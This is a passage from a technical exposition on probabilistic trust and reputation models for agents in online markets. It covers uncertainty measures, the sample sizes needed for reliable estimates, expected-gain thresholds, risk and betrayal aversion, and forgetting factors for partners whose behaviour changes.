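Researchers still use this measure in fields beyond online markets. *PaTAS* (2025) applies it to trust in neural networks, and *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) applies it to structured arguments that a system meets its requirements. Both replace the 2 in the formula with an adjustable prior weight, W. The larger W is, the more slowly uncertainty falls as evidence accumulates. After ten outcomes, uncertainty is 0.17 if W is 2 and 0.5 if W is 10.

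Wang and Singh object that subjective logic ignores conflict. They compare their certainty with an earlier version of Jøsang's formula, which assigns a certainty of 0.80 to any record of four outcomes, however they split. In a 2002 model by Yu and Singh, the certainty is 1.00, because only neutral outcomes count as a source of uncertainty. One defence of subjective logic is that a mixed record need not mean the buyer knows little about the seller. *PaTAS* distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance in the process itself. If a seller decides whether to cheat by tossing a coin, a buyer with 200 orders will have a mixed record and know the seller's habits well, but will still be unable to predict the next order.

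On the narrower question of how precisely the buyer knows d, however, Wang and Singh are right that the mix matters. The standard deviation of the posterior curve, a measure of its width, is

√( d(1 − d) / (r + s + 3) )

For a given number of outcomes, the standard deviation of the estimate is largest when d is 0.5. Adding one defection to a record of ten deliveries raises it from 0.077 to 0.096, so the buyer's estimate becomes less precise. But uncertainty in subjective logic falls slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. TRAVOS confidence, which also depends on the mix of deliveries and defections, falls from 0.89 to 0.71 with a margin of 0.1.

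### Deciding in advance how many orders are enough

All three of these numbers describe a record that the trustor already has. Mui and colleagues ask instead how many encounters a trustor needs before it can rely on the raw frequency. Their answer uses the Chernoff–Hoeffding bound, a limit on how often an average of independent outcomes strays far from its true value. If a buyer places m orders, the probability that the observed frequency of defection misses the true d by ε or more is at most

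2 × exp(−2mε²)

Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the buyer will accept, and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. A margin of 0.1 then requires 185 orders, and a margin of 0.05 requires 738. Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number because ε is squared. Few buyers place 738 orders of the same kind with one seller, so most pairs of agents have too short a record for the 0.05 margin.

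The bound requires more orders than necessary. Chen (2007), in *Exact Computation of Minimum Sample Size for Estimation of Binomial Parameters*, calculated the smallest number that gives the same guarantee. The guarantee has to hold for every possible true probability, and there are infinitely many, but Chen proved that the worst case always falls within a finite set of values, which a computer can check one by one. At 95% confidence, the exact minimum is 101 orders for a margin of 0.1 and 391 for a margin of 0.05, a little over half of what the bound requires. An older bound, from Bernoulli's theorem, would require 500 and 2,000 orders respectively.

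Even the exact figures assume that the trustor knows nothing about its partner, so they must be large enough to cover partners that defect about half the time. If a buyer already knew that a seller defected on 5% of orders, about 80 orders would be enough for the observed frequency to land within 0.05 of the true rate with 95% probability. A buyer does not know this in advance, but it may know that sellers in its market rarely defect on more than, say, one order in five. Chen's method also accepts a narrower range of possible rates such as this.

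Mui and colleagues use m as a threshold for reliability. They give full weight to an estimate based on m or more encounters. For fewer encounters, the weight is the number of encounters divided by m. With m at 185, a record of ten orders has a weight of 0.05. They describe this linear rule as a first approximation, and it discounts medium-sized records heavily. A record of 46 orders gets a quarter of the full weight, although its typical error is only twice that of a record of 185. This is because the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders.

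They also treat an estimate as unreliable if the partner's reciprocity, the share of encounters in which both agents cooperated or both defected, falls below the required confidence level. This confuses how well a partner behaves with how well the trustor knows that behaviour. A seller that defected on half of an honest buyer's orders would fail the test even after 10,000 orders, when the buyer would know its cheating probability very precisely.

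### Records without a defection

A buyer whose seller has always delivered mainly wants to know how high d could still be. With a uniform prior, the probability that d exceeds a value x after n deliveries and no defections is

P(d > x) = (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹

Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit that the buyer can be 95% sure d does not exceed. After ten deliveries, the limit is 24%. The buyer estimates d at only 8%, but the record is still compatible with a seller that keeps the money on almost a quarter of its orders.

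| Deliveries without a defection | Estimate of d | 95% upper limit on d |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 23.8% |
| 28 | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| 58 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| 298 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

The limit falls below 5% after 58 deliveries in a row and below 1% after 298. For long records, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of orders, so ruling out a cheating rate one fifth as high takes about five times as many orders.

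A favourable prior helps little. A buyer that starts from Beta(9, 1) still needs 50 deliveries to bring the limit below 5% and 290 to bring it below 1%. A single defection has a much larger effect than such a prior. With a uniform prior, one defection in the record raises the number of orders needed to bring the limit below 5% from 58 to 92.

Rare cheating is the hardest kind to rule out because a seller that rarely cheats looks much like one that never does. A seller that cheats on half of its orders has about one chance in a thousand of delivering ten times in a row, so ten deliveries are strong evidence against it. A seller that cheats on 1% of orders has a 90% chance of delivering ten in a row and a 37% chance of delivering 100. A seller that never cheats is only about 1% more likely to make each delivery, so a spotless record has to reach 299 orders before that seller is 20 times as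 likely to have produced it as the one that cheats on 1%.

Measuring a low rate precisely is just as slow. A margin of 0.05 can't distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 4%, so the buyer needs a margin proportional to the rate. Chen treats this case separately, as relative error. By the usual normal approximation, estimating the rate to within half its value with 95% confidence takes about 290 orders if the rate is 5%, and about 1,500 if it is 1%.

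These figures also assume that every order was a separate opportunity to cheat. If a seller ships 58 parcels under a single contract and decides once whether to honour it, the buyer has seen one decision, and the upper limit on the risk should be 78% rather than 5%.

### Where the measures disagree

The next table applies the measures to five records. TRAVOS confidence uses a margin of 0.1, and every column assumes a uniform prior.

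| Record (r, s) | Estimate of d | TRAVOS confidence | Wang and Singh's certainty | Subjective logic's uncertainty | 95% upper limit on d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| (5, 5) | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.73 |
| (7, 1) | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| (10, 0) | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.72 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| (100, 100) | 0.50 | 0.996 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.56 |

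Subjective logic, TRAVOS, and Wang and Singh's measure all rank (100, 100) as far firmer than (1, 1), which solves the original problem of telling those two records apart. They differ on (5, 5) and (7, 1). Subjective logic ranks (5, 5) as slightly firmer because it contains two more outcomes. TRAVOS and Wang and Singh's measure rank (7, 1) as firmer because its outcomes are more consistent, which makes its curve narrower.

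Which figure a trustor should use depends on what it wants to do. TRAVOS confidence is the easiest to interpret because it is the probability that a definite statement is true. It suits an agent that has a tolerable error in mind and must decide whether to gather more evidence, but it is a poor guide to rare cheating. With a margin of 0.1, confidence in the estimate for a seller reaches 95% after only 18 deliveries without a defection, even though the seller's true cheating rate could easily be 10%.

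Wang and Singh's certainty needs no margin, but a certainty of 0.72 is not a 72% chance that something is true. They designed it mainly for agents that exchange reports. An agent can convert its record into belief, disbelief and uncertainty and send these to another agent, which can recover the record exactly. There is no simple formula for converting back, so a program has to search for the answer. Subjective logic also converts in both directions but needs only simple arithmetic, and its uncertainty directly gives the prior's weight in an estimate.

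The Chernoff–Hoeffding bound is for planning, since it guarantees a level of accuracy whatever the partner turns out to be like. Once the buyer has a record, the bound uses only the record's length. The upper limit on d is the most direct figure for a buyer concerned only about being cheated, because it leaves out the harmless possibility that the seller is better than it looks. Whether a less certain estimate should also change the buyer's decision is a separate question.

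### Tests of Wang and Singh's measure

Wang and Singh tested their measure on Amazon marketplace ratings of five sellers of a film soundtrack. They split each one-to-five-star rating between cooperation and defection, so two stars counted as a quarter of a cooperation and three quarters of a defection. They then predicted each rating from the seller's earlier ones. The table shows the average error in stars.

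| Method | Seller A | Seller B | Seller C | Seller D | Seller E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of past ratings | 0.473 | 0.287 | 0.233 | 0.135 | 0.502 |
| Jøsang's formula | 0.557 | 0.333 | 0.375 | 0.195 | 0.530 |
| Wang and Singh's formula | 0.388 | 0.244 | 0.186 | 0.122 | 0.445 |

Their method had the lowest error for every seller, between 10% and 20% below that of the plain average. They found the same pattern for an artificial seller whose ratings they made by joining the real sellers' ratings.

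These results are hard to reconcile with the prediction rule that Wang and Singh describe. They predict the next rating from the belief value, which is the share of positive evidence multiplied by the certainty. Since certainty is always below 1, this prediction is always lower than the plain average. Wang and Singh also note that ratings on such marketplaces are mostly high. If most of a seller's ratings are above their average, lowering the prediction should make the typical error larger. Jøsang's formula also lowers the prediction and, as expected, did worse than the average. Wang and Singh's formula should have done worse still, because its certainty is smaller than Jøsang's for the same record.

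The test also doesn't show whether the measure of certainty is useful. Such a measure is useful if high-certainty estimates are closer to the truth than low-certainty ones. Wang and Singh could have sorted their predictions by certainty and compared the errors, but they report only the average error of all predictions.

Wang and colleagues came closer to a direct comparison in a 2011 simulation. An agent received reports about a service provider from another agent, checked them against 50 dealings of its own in each of 100 rounds, and updated its trust in the other agent. Two of the four methods measured the accuracy of a report in almost the same way, but one weighted it by Wang and Singh's certainty and the other by Jøsang's. Wang and colleagues describe the differences in average prediction error between the methods as not significant. Their paper also compares methods on Amazon ratings,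 but those methods all use the same certainty formula and differ in how they discount old ratings.

Two larger datasets come from networks in which people rate each other. In FilmTrust, 538 users gave 1,234 ratings of one another's taste in films. The other is a network of 39,246 encryption keys, with 317,979 endorsements by owners of each other's keys. Hang, Wang and Singh (2008) describe the test in *Operators for Propagating Trust and their Evaluation in Social Networks*. They hide one person's rating of another, estimate it from the chains of ratings that still connect the two, and compare the estimate with the hidden value. Wang and Singh report that methods built on their certainty measure did better than other methods on both networks.

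Neither network contains records of past dealings, however, so Hang and colleagues had to invent them. In the simpler of their two conversions, a FilmTrust rating of 4 out of 10 became the record (4, 6). Every FilmTrust record therefore had exactly ten outcomes, so there were no differences in length for a measure of certainty to detect.

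## What the probability says about risk, and what it leaves out

Yu and colleagues define interaction risk as the probability of being cheated, which is narrower than the everyday meaning of "risk". By this definition, a seller with a cheating probability, d, of 0.1 is equally risky whether the buyer orders a $5 cable or a $5,000 printer. In *Risk and Trust*, Nickel and Vaesen (2012) allow the word to mean a possible future harm, the probability of that harm, or its expected disutility (how bad the harm would be, weighted by its probability).

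### The case for using the probability alone

Keeping the size of the harm separate from d puts every partner on the same scale, so a buyer can compare a parts seller with a courier. The buyer can also learn d from counts, without putting a price on a late delivery or a lost customer. If the buyer stored expected losses instead, it would have to revise its records whenever prices changed.

A buyer that knows its stakes still needs d, which is usually the hardest figure to find. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman (1982) compared placing trust to placing a bet, where only the chance of winning, the possible gain and the possible loss matter. He added that the chance of winning is often the least well known of the three.

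One of his examples is a telephone call to the London merchant bank Hambros on a Friday afternoon. A Norwegian shipowner needed £200,000 within half an hour because a shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his ship until it received the cash. The manager arranged the payment within minutes and without a contract. He knew exactly how much the bank could lose. The gain, mainly future business from the shipowner, was harder to calculate, but the manager described such decisions as an equation in which the only unknown was whether the loan would work out.

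When sellers offer the same goods on the same terms, the buyer can choose between them using d alone, because the seller with the lowest d also offers the lowest expected loss and the highest expected gain. The buyer needs more than d when the terms differ or when deciding whether to order at all.

### How low the probability has to be

Suppose the buyer pays $90 in advance for parts that are worth $100 to it. Compared with not ordering, it gains $10 if the parts arrive and loses $90 if the seller keeps the money. If G stands for the gain and L for the loss, the expected gain from ordering is

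(1 − d) × G − d × L

This is positive when

d < G / (G + L)

Coleman states the same rule in terms of odds. A trustor should place trust if P / (1 − P) is greater than L / G, where P = 1 − d is the probability that the trustee is trustworthy. The rule is for a risk-neutral trustor, one that cares only about the average result.

In the example, the threshold is 10/100, or 0.10. With a uniform prior, a buyer that has received all ten of its earlier orders estimates d at 1/12, or 0.083. Its expected gain from ordering is $1.67, so it should order. If it had instead received eight out of eight orders, d would be exactly 0.10 and the expected gain would be zero, so it would have no reason to prefer either choice.

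The next table shows how many deliveries without a defection a buyer needs before the expected gain becomes positive.

| Loss as a multiple of gain | Threshold for d | Deliveries needed, uniform prior | Deliveries needed, Beta(9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 9 | 1 |
| 49 | 0.02 | 49 | 41 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 99 | 91 |

With the uniform prior, the number of deliveries a buyer needs equals the ratio of loss to gain. A buyer that starts from Beta(9, 1), and so expects nine deliveries in ten, needs far fewer when the ratio is modest. When the loss is 99 times the gain, both buyers need a long record.

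The threshold also shows when more information is worth having. Coleman argues that a trustor seeks information to move its estimate away from the point of indifference, so it can be sure of making the right choice. One defection would raise d to 0.15 for the buyer with ten deliveries, and that buyer would stop ordering, while a buyer with a threshold of 0.50 would keep ordering after the same defection.

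The rule can also favour the less reliable of two sellers. Suppose one seller charges $90 for the parts and has a d of 0.02, while another charges $80 and has a d of 0.05. The expected gain is $8 from the first and $15 from the second. So the consensus that a trustor should always choose the most reputable partner holds only if partners offer similar terms.

The buyer has to measure G and L against its best alternative, which may be worse than keeping its money. Jøsang and Lo Presti, in *Analysing the Relationship between Risk and Trust*, give the example of a person who escapes from a fire by climbing down a damaged rope. The rope may well break, but staying would mean almost certain death, so even a very high probability of failure is acceptable.

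### Expected loss and risk aversion

Multiplying d by L is a simple way to include the stakes in the measure of risk. If a buyer orders a $5 cable from a seller with a d of 0.2, its expected loss is $1. If it orders a $500 printer from a seller with a d of 0.02, its expected loss is $10. The printer is the riskier order by this measure, although its seller is only a tenth as likely to cheat.

Expected loss leaves out the gain, so it isn't enough to decide whether to order. By this measure, a 10% chance of losing $90 and a 0.1% chance of losing $9,000 are also equally risky, since both have an expected loss of $9. But a buyer with $10,000 could easily absorb a $90 loss, while a $9,000 loss would nearly ruin it.

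*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) deals with ruinous losses by adding a limit on "acceptable damage". The agent refuses any interaction that could cause more damage than this, however unlikely the loss and however large the possible gain. This protects the agent from ruin, but it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $9,000 the same as a one-in-a-million chance.

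In *Risk Models for Trust-Based Access Control (TBAC)*, Dimmock, Bacon and colleagues use expected utility, the standard economic theory of choice under risk. Their agent assigns a utility to each combination of an action it could take and a state the world might be in. It then chooses the action with the highest average utility, weighted by the probability of each state. If several actions tie, it picks the one whose utility varies least.

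Dimmock and colleagues applied the method to a spam filter. Users on a network report which emails are spam, and each user's program records how often the others' reports prove correct. The program uses these records to estimate p, the probability that a new message is spam. Marking a message as spam has a utility of 1 if it is spam and −E if it is genuine, and letting any message through has a utility of 0. The filter should therefore mark a message if p is greater than E / (1 + E). This is Coleman's rule with a gain of 1 and a loss of E, so if E is 9, p must be above 90%.

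Utility can also express risk aversion if each further dollar lost reduces it by more than the one before. Economists often use logarithmic utility, which gives equal weight to equal percentage changes in wealth. Two buyers with this utility function and the same estimate of d can make different choices if one has less money. A buyer with $1,000 would place the $90 order if d were below 0.095, almost the same threshold as before. A buyer with only $100 would need d to be below 0.040, because a defection would leave it with $10. With a uniform prior, that buyer would need to see 24 deliveries without a defection instead of nine.

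So far, L has been a fixed amount, but the size of a loss can depend on the partner. A late delivery might cost the buyer a few dollars if the seller is careful, but lose it a customer if the seller is careless. Wagealla, Carbone and colleagues, in *A Formal Model for Trust Lifecycle Management*, therefore give each outcome a family of curves that show how likely different costs and benefits are. The agent chooses a curve according to its trust in the partner. After the interaction, it works out which level of trust would have best predicted the actual cost, and adjusts its trust accordingly. However, somebody has to supply all these curves, and a short record contains too few defections to check them.

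### Reliability trust and decision trust

Even when the expected gain is positive, few people would stake everything they own on one transaction. Jøsang and Lo Presti therefore relate the probability of success to the share of its capital that an agent will risk. They describe the agent's attitude to risk with a "decision surface", which gives the largest acceptable share for each combination of probability and gain. The agent accepts a transaction only if it lies below the surface.

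They illustrate the idea with the formula

F = pᵏᐟᵍ

where F is the largest share of its capital that the agent will risk, p is the probability of success, g is the gain as a multiple of the stake, and k is a number that is higher for more cautious agents. For a given transaction, the agent can work backwards from the share at stake to the lowest acceptable p, which is the cut-off.

Jøsang and Lo Presti then separate two meanings of trust. Reliability trust is p itself, the trustor's estimate that the transaction will succeed, and equals 1 − d. Decision trust measures how far p lies above or below the cut-off, on a scale from −1 to 1:

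- If p is above the cut-off c, decision trust is (p − c) / (1 − c).
- If p is below the cut-off, decision trust is (p − c) / c.
- If p equals the cut-off, decision trust is 0 and the agent is undecided.

Suppose a buyer has $1,000 and k is 3. It has received all ten orders it placed with a seller, so its reliability trust in the seller is 0.917. It would gain one ninth of the price of each new order, as in the $90 example.

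| Price of order | Share of capital | Cut-off for p | Decision trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.01 | 0.843 | 0.47 |
| $90 | 0.09 | 0.915 | 0.02 |
| $450 | 0.45 | 0.971 | −0.06 |

The buyer trusts the seller with $90 but not with $450, although its estimate of the seller's reliability is the same for both orders. "I trust this seller" can therefore be true of one order and false of another.

The seller's d of 0.083 is almost three times the 0.029 that the buyer would accept for the $450 order, even though a decision trust of −0.06 seems close to zero. The formula also lets the buyer accept orders that lose money on average. An order with a gain of one ninth breaks even only if p is 0.9, yet the buyer would place the $10 order with any seller whose p is above 0.843. Jøsang and Lo Presti present the formula only as an example of an attitude to risk, and a designer could add the condition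 that the expected gain must be positive.

### Risk as the worst plausible shortfall

Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues (2004), in *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation*, build both the size of a loss and the trustor's uncertainty into the trust value. For each issue in a contract, such as price, delivery date or quality, the trustor calculates the difference between the utility the partner promised and the utility the partner delivered in each past contract. It then estimates a range for the average difference, such as a 95% confidence interval.

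The trustor matches this range to the labels "good", "average" and "bad", and combines the result with other agents' reports. Ramchurn and colleagues treat the worst value still in the range, the "maximum expected loss", as the risk. Trust is 1 minus this loss, which can be at most 1.

Suppose a seller's deliveries have fallen short by 0.1 on average, with an interval from 0 to 0.2. If we ignore the labels and the reports, the buyer's trust is 0.8. Another seller with the same average but more consistent results might have an interval from 0.08 to 0.12, which gives a trust of 0.88.

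The word "maximum" is misleading, however, because the interval is for the average loss, not the loss on a single order. Suppose a seller takes the money and delivers nothing on 100 of a buyer's 1,000 orders, and delivers the rest perfectly. The upper end of the interval is a shortfall of only about 0.12, but the buyer could still lose its whole payment on the next order. Short records cause a different problem. Two perfect deliveries show no variation, so the interval shrinks to a single point at zero loss, and a buyer relying only on its own experience would trust the seller completely. Ramchurn and colleagues give other agents' reports more weight when a record is short, but this helps only if others have dealt with the seller.

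### One order or many

The threshold rule uses only d, so it ignores how certain the trustor is of its estimate. For a single order, a risk-neutral buyer loses nothing by this. If x is the seller's true cheating probability, the expected gain is

G − (G + L) × x

This is a straight line in x, so its average over the possible values of x is G − (G + L) × d, however widely those values are spread. With a uniform prior, the records (8, 0) and (89, 9) both give a d of 0.10, and both put the buyer exactly at the threshold for the $90 order. The same argument applies to a risk-averse buyer that maximises expected utility, because expected utility is also a straight line in x.

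Uncertainty about x can matter when the buyer commits to several orders in advance. Suppose a seller has delivered ten orders out of ten, and the buyer needs ten more deliveries to complete a machine that is useless if any part is missing. The buyer might calculate the chance of success as (11/12)¹⁰, or 0.42. This would be correct if it knew that the seller's cheating probability was exactly 1/12. In fact, each further delivery would be new evidence that the seller is reliable and would raise the probability of the next one. The chance of ten more deliveries is

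11/12 × 12/13 × 13/14 × … × 20/21 = 11/21

or 0.52. Each numerator after the first cancels the denominator before it.

Several defections are also more likely than the simple calculation suggests. The probability of three or more in the ten orders is 9.0%, compared with 4.4% if the buyer knew that x was 1/12. The difference arises because all ten orders share the same unknown x, so a value above or below 1/12 changes the risk on every order.

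The best way to place the orders therefore depends on what the buyer is trying to avoid. If it needs all ten parts, it should order them from one seller with a record of (10, 0). This gives it a 52% chance of getting every part, compared with 42% if it orders one part from each of ten unrelated sellers with the same record. If it could survive two losses but not three, it should use the ten sellers, which would cut the probability of ruin from 9.0% to 4.4%. The expected number of defections is 0.83 in both cases, so a risk-neutral buyer that values each delivery separately would have no preference.

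Dimmock and colleagues also let a designer set a minimum amount of information an agent needs before it acts. Their reason is that people do not feel confident about a decision when they know too little. For a single order, this minimum can make an agent turn down a worthwhile deal. The minimum makes more sense if the designer doubts the prior, which largely determines the estimate when the record is short, or if the agent can easily learn more. In the spam filter, a program that has too little information about a user can ask other users about their experiences.

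### Competence and willingness

A d of 0.2 could describe a well-meaning seller that loses track of one order in five, or an efficient seller that keeps the money on one order in five. Castelfranchi and Falcone object to reducing trust to one probability because doing so merges cases like these. They see trust as a set of beliefs about the partner, including whether it is competent and willing to do the task.

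They accept that these beliefs lead to a probability, and offer a formula for the degree of trust:

trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

The three factors are how strongly the trustor believes that circumstances will allow the partner to act, that the partner is able to act, and that it will do so. If circumstances are no obstacle, the disorganised seller might score 0.8 for ability and 1 for willingness, and the dishonest seller the reverse, so the product is 0.8 for both. Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, which may be wrong. For example, a seller that struggles with an order may also be more tempted to abandon it.

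Castelfranchi and Falcone are partly criticising the economist Oliver Williamson, who argued that the notion of trust adds nothing to the analysis of calculated risk. They agree that he would be right if trust were only a subjective probability. But they argue that beliefs about the partner explain how people arrive at that probability and how they can change it. A father who worries about the boy walking his daughter home would ask about the boy's character and upbringing, not about the probability of an assault. A theory that contains only the probability cannot explain why the boy's character is relevant to the risk but the colour of his car is not.

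A buyer loses $90 if the parts do not arrive, whatever the reason. If it has a long record of dealing with the seller and keeps placing the same kind of order under the same conditions, the record reflects both the seller's ability and its willingness to deliver, so the buyer can use d without knowing how much each contributes.

The reply fails if the buyer can change the conditions. A penalty for failing to deliver might persuade the dishonest seller to ship every order but do little for the disorganised one. Simpler orders might help the disorganised seller more than the dishonest one. Castelfranchi and Falcone similarly argue that if the obstacle lies outside the partner, the remedy is to provide safeguards or better infrastructure rather than to work on the partner's motivation.

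It also fails if the task changes. A complicated order is more likely to defeat the disorganised seller, while a valuable one gives the dishonest seller more reason to cheat, and that seller may have been waiting for such an order. Ramchurn and colleagues guard against this by letting the trustor use only past contracts of similar value. They also leave out any part of a past contract that an institution enforced, so that a seller does not earn trust for behaviour the institution guaranteed. Both filters make the record more relevant but shorter.

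Finally, the two sellers may cause different losses. The disorganised seller might refund the payment when the buyer complains, so the buyer would lose only some time. The dishonest seller would keep the money. If the record counts each failure as one defection, d is the same for both sellers even though L differs.

### Betrayal aversion

People may also care why they lost, even when the amount is the same. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, tested whether people treat trusting a stranger as they would any other gamble. They recruited 145 students in the Boston area and gave some of them a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that paid either $15 or $8. The experiment had three versions, and each student took part in only one:

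- In the trust game, a second student decided the result of the gamble. This student could give both players $15, or take $22 and leave the first player with $8.
- In the risky dictator game, a random draw decided between the same pairs of payments. The second student received money but made no decision.
- In the decision problem, a random draw decided the result and there was no second student.

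Bohnet and Zeckhauser asked each first player how high the probability of receiving $15 had to be for them to take the gamble. If the actual probability was at least that high, the gamble went ahead. Otherwise, the player received $10. First players did not know the actual probability and could not influence it, so they had no reason to misstate their minimum. In the trust game, the actual probability was the share of second players who chose the equal payment.

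G is $5 and L is $2, so under the threshold rule a risk-neutral player should accept any probability above 2/7, or about 0.29. The next table shows the average answers.

| Version | First players | Lowest acceptable probability of $15 | Highest acceptable d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision problem | 25 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Risky dictator game | 29 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Trust game | 31 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

The players demanded much better odds when another person made the decision. The average player in the trust game required a probability of 0.54, at which the gamble pays $11.78 on average, about $1.50 more than the $10.24 it pays at 0.32. The two versions with a random draw gave similar results, which suggests that concern about the second player's payment did not cause the difference. Bohnet and Zeckhauser concluded that people suffer a "betrayal cost" on top of the lost money. The players also demanded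 far better odds than they faced, since only 29% of the second players chose the equal payment.

Bohnet, Greig and colleagues (2008), in *Betrayal Aversion*, repeated the experiment with 688 students in five other countries and gave a formula for the betrayal cost. They set the utility of the good outcome at 1 and that of the bad outcome at 0 when chance decides, and at −b when a person does. If s is the lowest acceptable probability in the risky dictator game, the lowest acceptable probability in the trust game should be

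(s + b) / (1 + b)

The averages from the first experiment imply that b was about 0.48, so being betrayed felt roughly one and a half times as bad as receiving $8 instead of $15 without being betrayed.

The difference between the trust game and the risky dictator game averaged 0.15 across the six countries. It was 0.25 in Oman, 0.22 in the United States, 0.16 in Turkey, 0.11 in Switzerland, 0.09 in China and 0.08 in Brazil. Bohnet and colleagues report a significant effect in all but China and Brazil, although the Swiss result is significant only at the 10% level. The American figure comes from the original experiment, so it is not a replication. The samples were small, with only 21 first players in each game in China, so the results there do not rule out a moderate effect.

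The difference could have other causes. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that players might dislike giving up control or having to judge a stranger's character. They prefer the betrayal explanation partly because employers in other experiments paid to punish employees who shirked. This evidence is indirect, since wanting to punish a cheat is different from avoiding a gamble because someone might cheat.

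Aimone and Houser (2012), in *What you don't know won't hurt you*, point out that loss aversion could also have contributed to the earlier results. To isolate betrayal aversion, they varied how players' uncertainty about the other person's choice was resolved, and still found a substantial effect when the probability stayed the same.

*Testing the Elicitation of the Minimum Acceptable Probability* found that people asked for the lowest probability they would accept give lower answers when they face worse prospects, although their minimum should not depend on what they expect. Bohnet and colleagues had considered that players might expect worse odds from a draw set up by the experimenters than from another student, but argued that this would not affect the answers. If it does, it would lower the answers in the risky dictator game and produce a difference between the games even without betrayal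 aversion.

The averages may also hide large differences between people. *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation* fitted a model with a separate betrayal parameter to people's choices. A reviewer noted that this parameter seemed to be zero for about half the participants.

A trustor that does mind betrayal can add its cost to the threshold rule. Suppose B is the extra cost of a deliberate defection and d₁ is the probability of one. The expected gain becomes

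(1 − d) × G − d × L − d₁ × B

For the $90 order after ten deliveries, the first two terms come to $1.67. If every defection would be deliberate, d₁ is also 0.083, and the buyer should refuse the order if B is more than $20. If every defection would be accidental, B makes no difference. The owner of a program that buys parts might mind being betrayed, even if the program does not. To account for that, the program would have to estimate how many defections are deliberate, which it can't do from the counts r and s alone.

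## Partners who change, and partners who wait before cheating

The beta formula assumes that a seller's cheating probability, d, never changes. But d can change with the seller's circumstances, for instance when a warehouse loses its best packer or a new owner cuts corners. A seller can also plan the change, delivering small orders until a large one is worth stealing. Giving old orders less weight helps a buyer keep up with changes in a seller's circumstances, but it offers little protection against a seller who is waiting for a large order to steal.

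### The forgetting factor

The usual remedy for drift is a forgetting factor, λ, between 0 and 1. Before the buyer records a new outcome, it multiplies both of its counts by λ:

- after a delivery, r becomes λr + 1 and s becomes λs
- after a defection, r becomes λr and s becomes λs + 1

The buyer still stores only two numbers. An order from n orders ago has weight λⁿ, so if λ is 0.9, an order loses half its weight after about seven more orders.

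Forgetting also limits the size of the record. The weights 1, λ, λ², ... add up to at most 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. Even a seller that has delivered a thousand orders in a row therefore has a record of about (10, 0) and a d of 1/12, or 0.083. One defection changes the record to (9, 1) and doubles d to 0.167. Without forgetting, one defection after 100 deliveries also roughly doubles d, but only from 0.010 to 0.019.

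The next table starts from a long run of deliveries. The last row has no forgetting and starts from exactly 100 deliveries.

| λ | Greatest weight of the record | Lowest possible d | d after one defection | Defections in a row before d exceeds 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.188 | 0.375 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 69 |
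| 1 | no limit | 0.010 (after 100) | 0.019 | 101 |

A buyer that forgets past behaviour quickly will notice trouble sooner, but it can never become sure of a good seller. With λ at 0.9, the 95% upper limit on d stays at about 24%, however long the seller behaves well. The buyer could also never accept an order that could lose it 49 times what it would gain, because that requires a d below 0.02. To accept such an order, it would need a λ of about 0.98 or more.

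ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone (2009) point out this limit on certainty in *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models*. They say that a λ of 0.9 leaves the buyer no more certain than eight ordinary observations would, although their formula gives ten. They also found little guidance on choosing λ. Buchegger and Le Boudec had suggested 1 − 1/m, where m is roughly the number of outcomes over which the partner's behaviour can be treated as constant, but gave no method for estimating m.

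### When forgetting helps

To find out when forgetting improves predictions, ElSalamouny and colleagues derived a formula for the error of an estimate that uses it. They assumed that the partner follows a hidden Markov model, moving at random between several states that the trustor cannot see, each with its own probability of cooperation. The error is the expected squared difference between the trustor's estimate and the true probability of cooperation in the next interaction, once the record is long.

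Their main example has four states, in which the partner cooperates with probability 1, 0.7, 0.3 or 0. After each interaction, the partner either stays in its state or moves to one of the other three, each with equal probability. The table shows the square root of their formula's result for this example, so that the errors are on the same scale as d.

| Chance of staying in the same state | Error without forgetting | Error with λ = 0.9 | Best λ | Error with best λ |
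|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.00 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.00 |
| 60% | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.00 |

Forgetting helps most when the partner changes occasionally. If a seller changes state about once in 100 orders, the buyer has time to learn each new state, and a good λ cuts the error from 0.38 to 0.14. If the seller never changes, forgetting only discards evidence, because every order is equally informative. Forgetting is also useless at 25%, where the seller in effect picks a new state at random for every order. Its last few orders don't help predict the next one, so the long-run average is the best available forecast.

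The best λ depends on how often the partner changes, which the buyer usually doesn't know. A λ of 0.9 is close to ideal for a seller whose behaviour stays the same 99% of the time, but far from ideal if that figure is 90%. ElSalamouny and colleagues conclude that the choice of λ is critical, and that forgetting makes sense only when changes are fairly rare.

### Modelling the change itself

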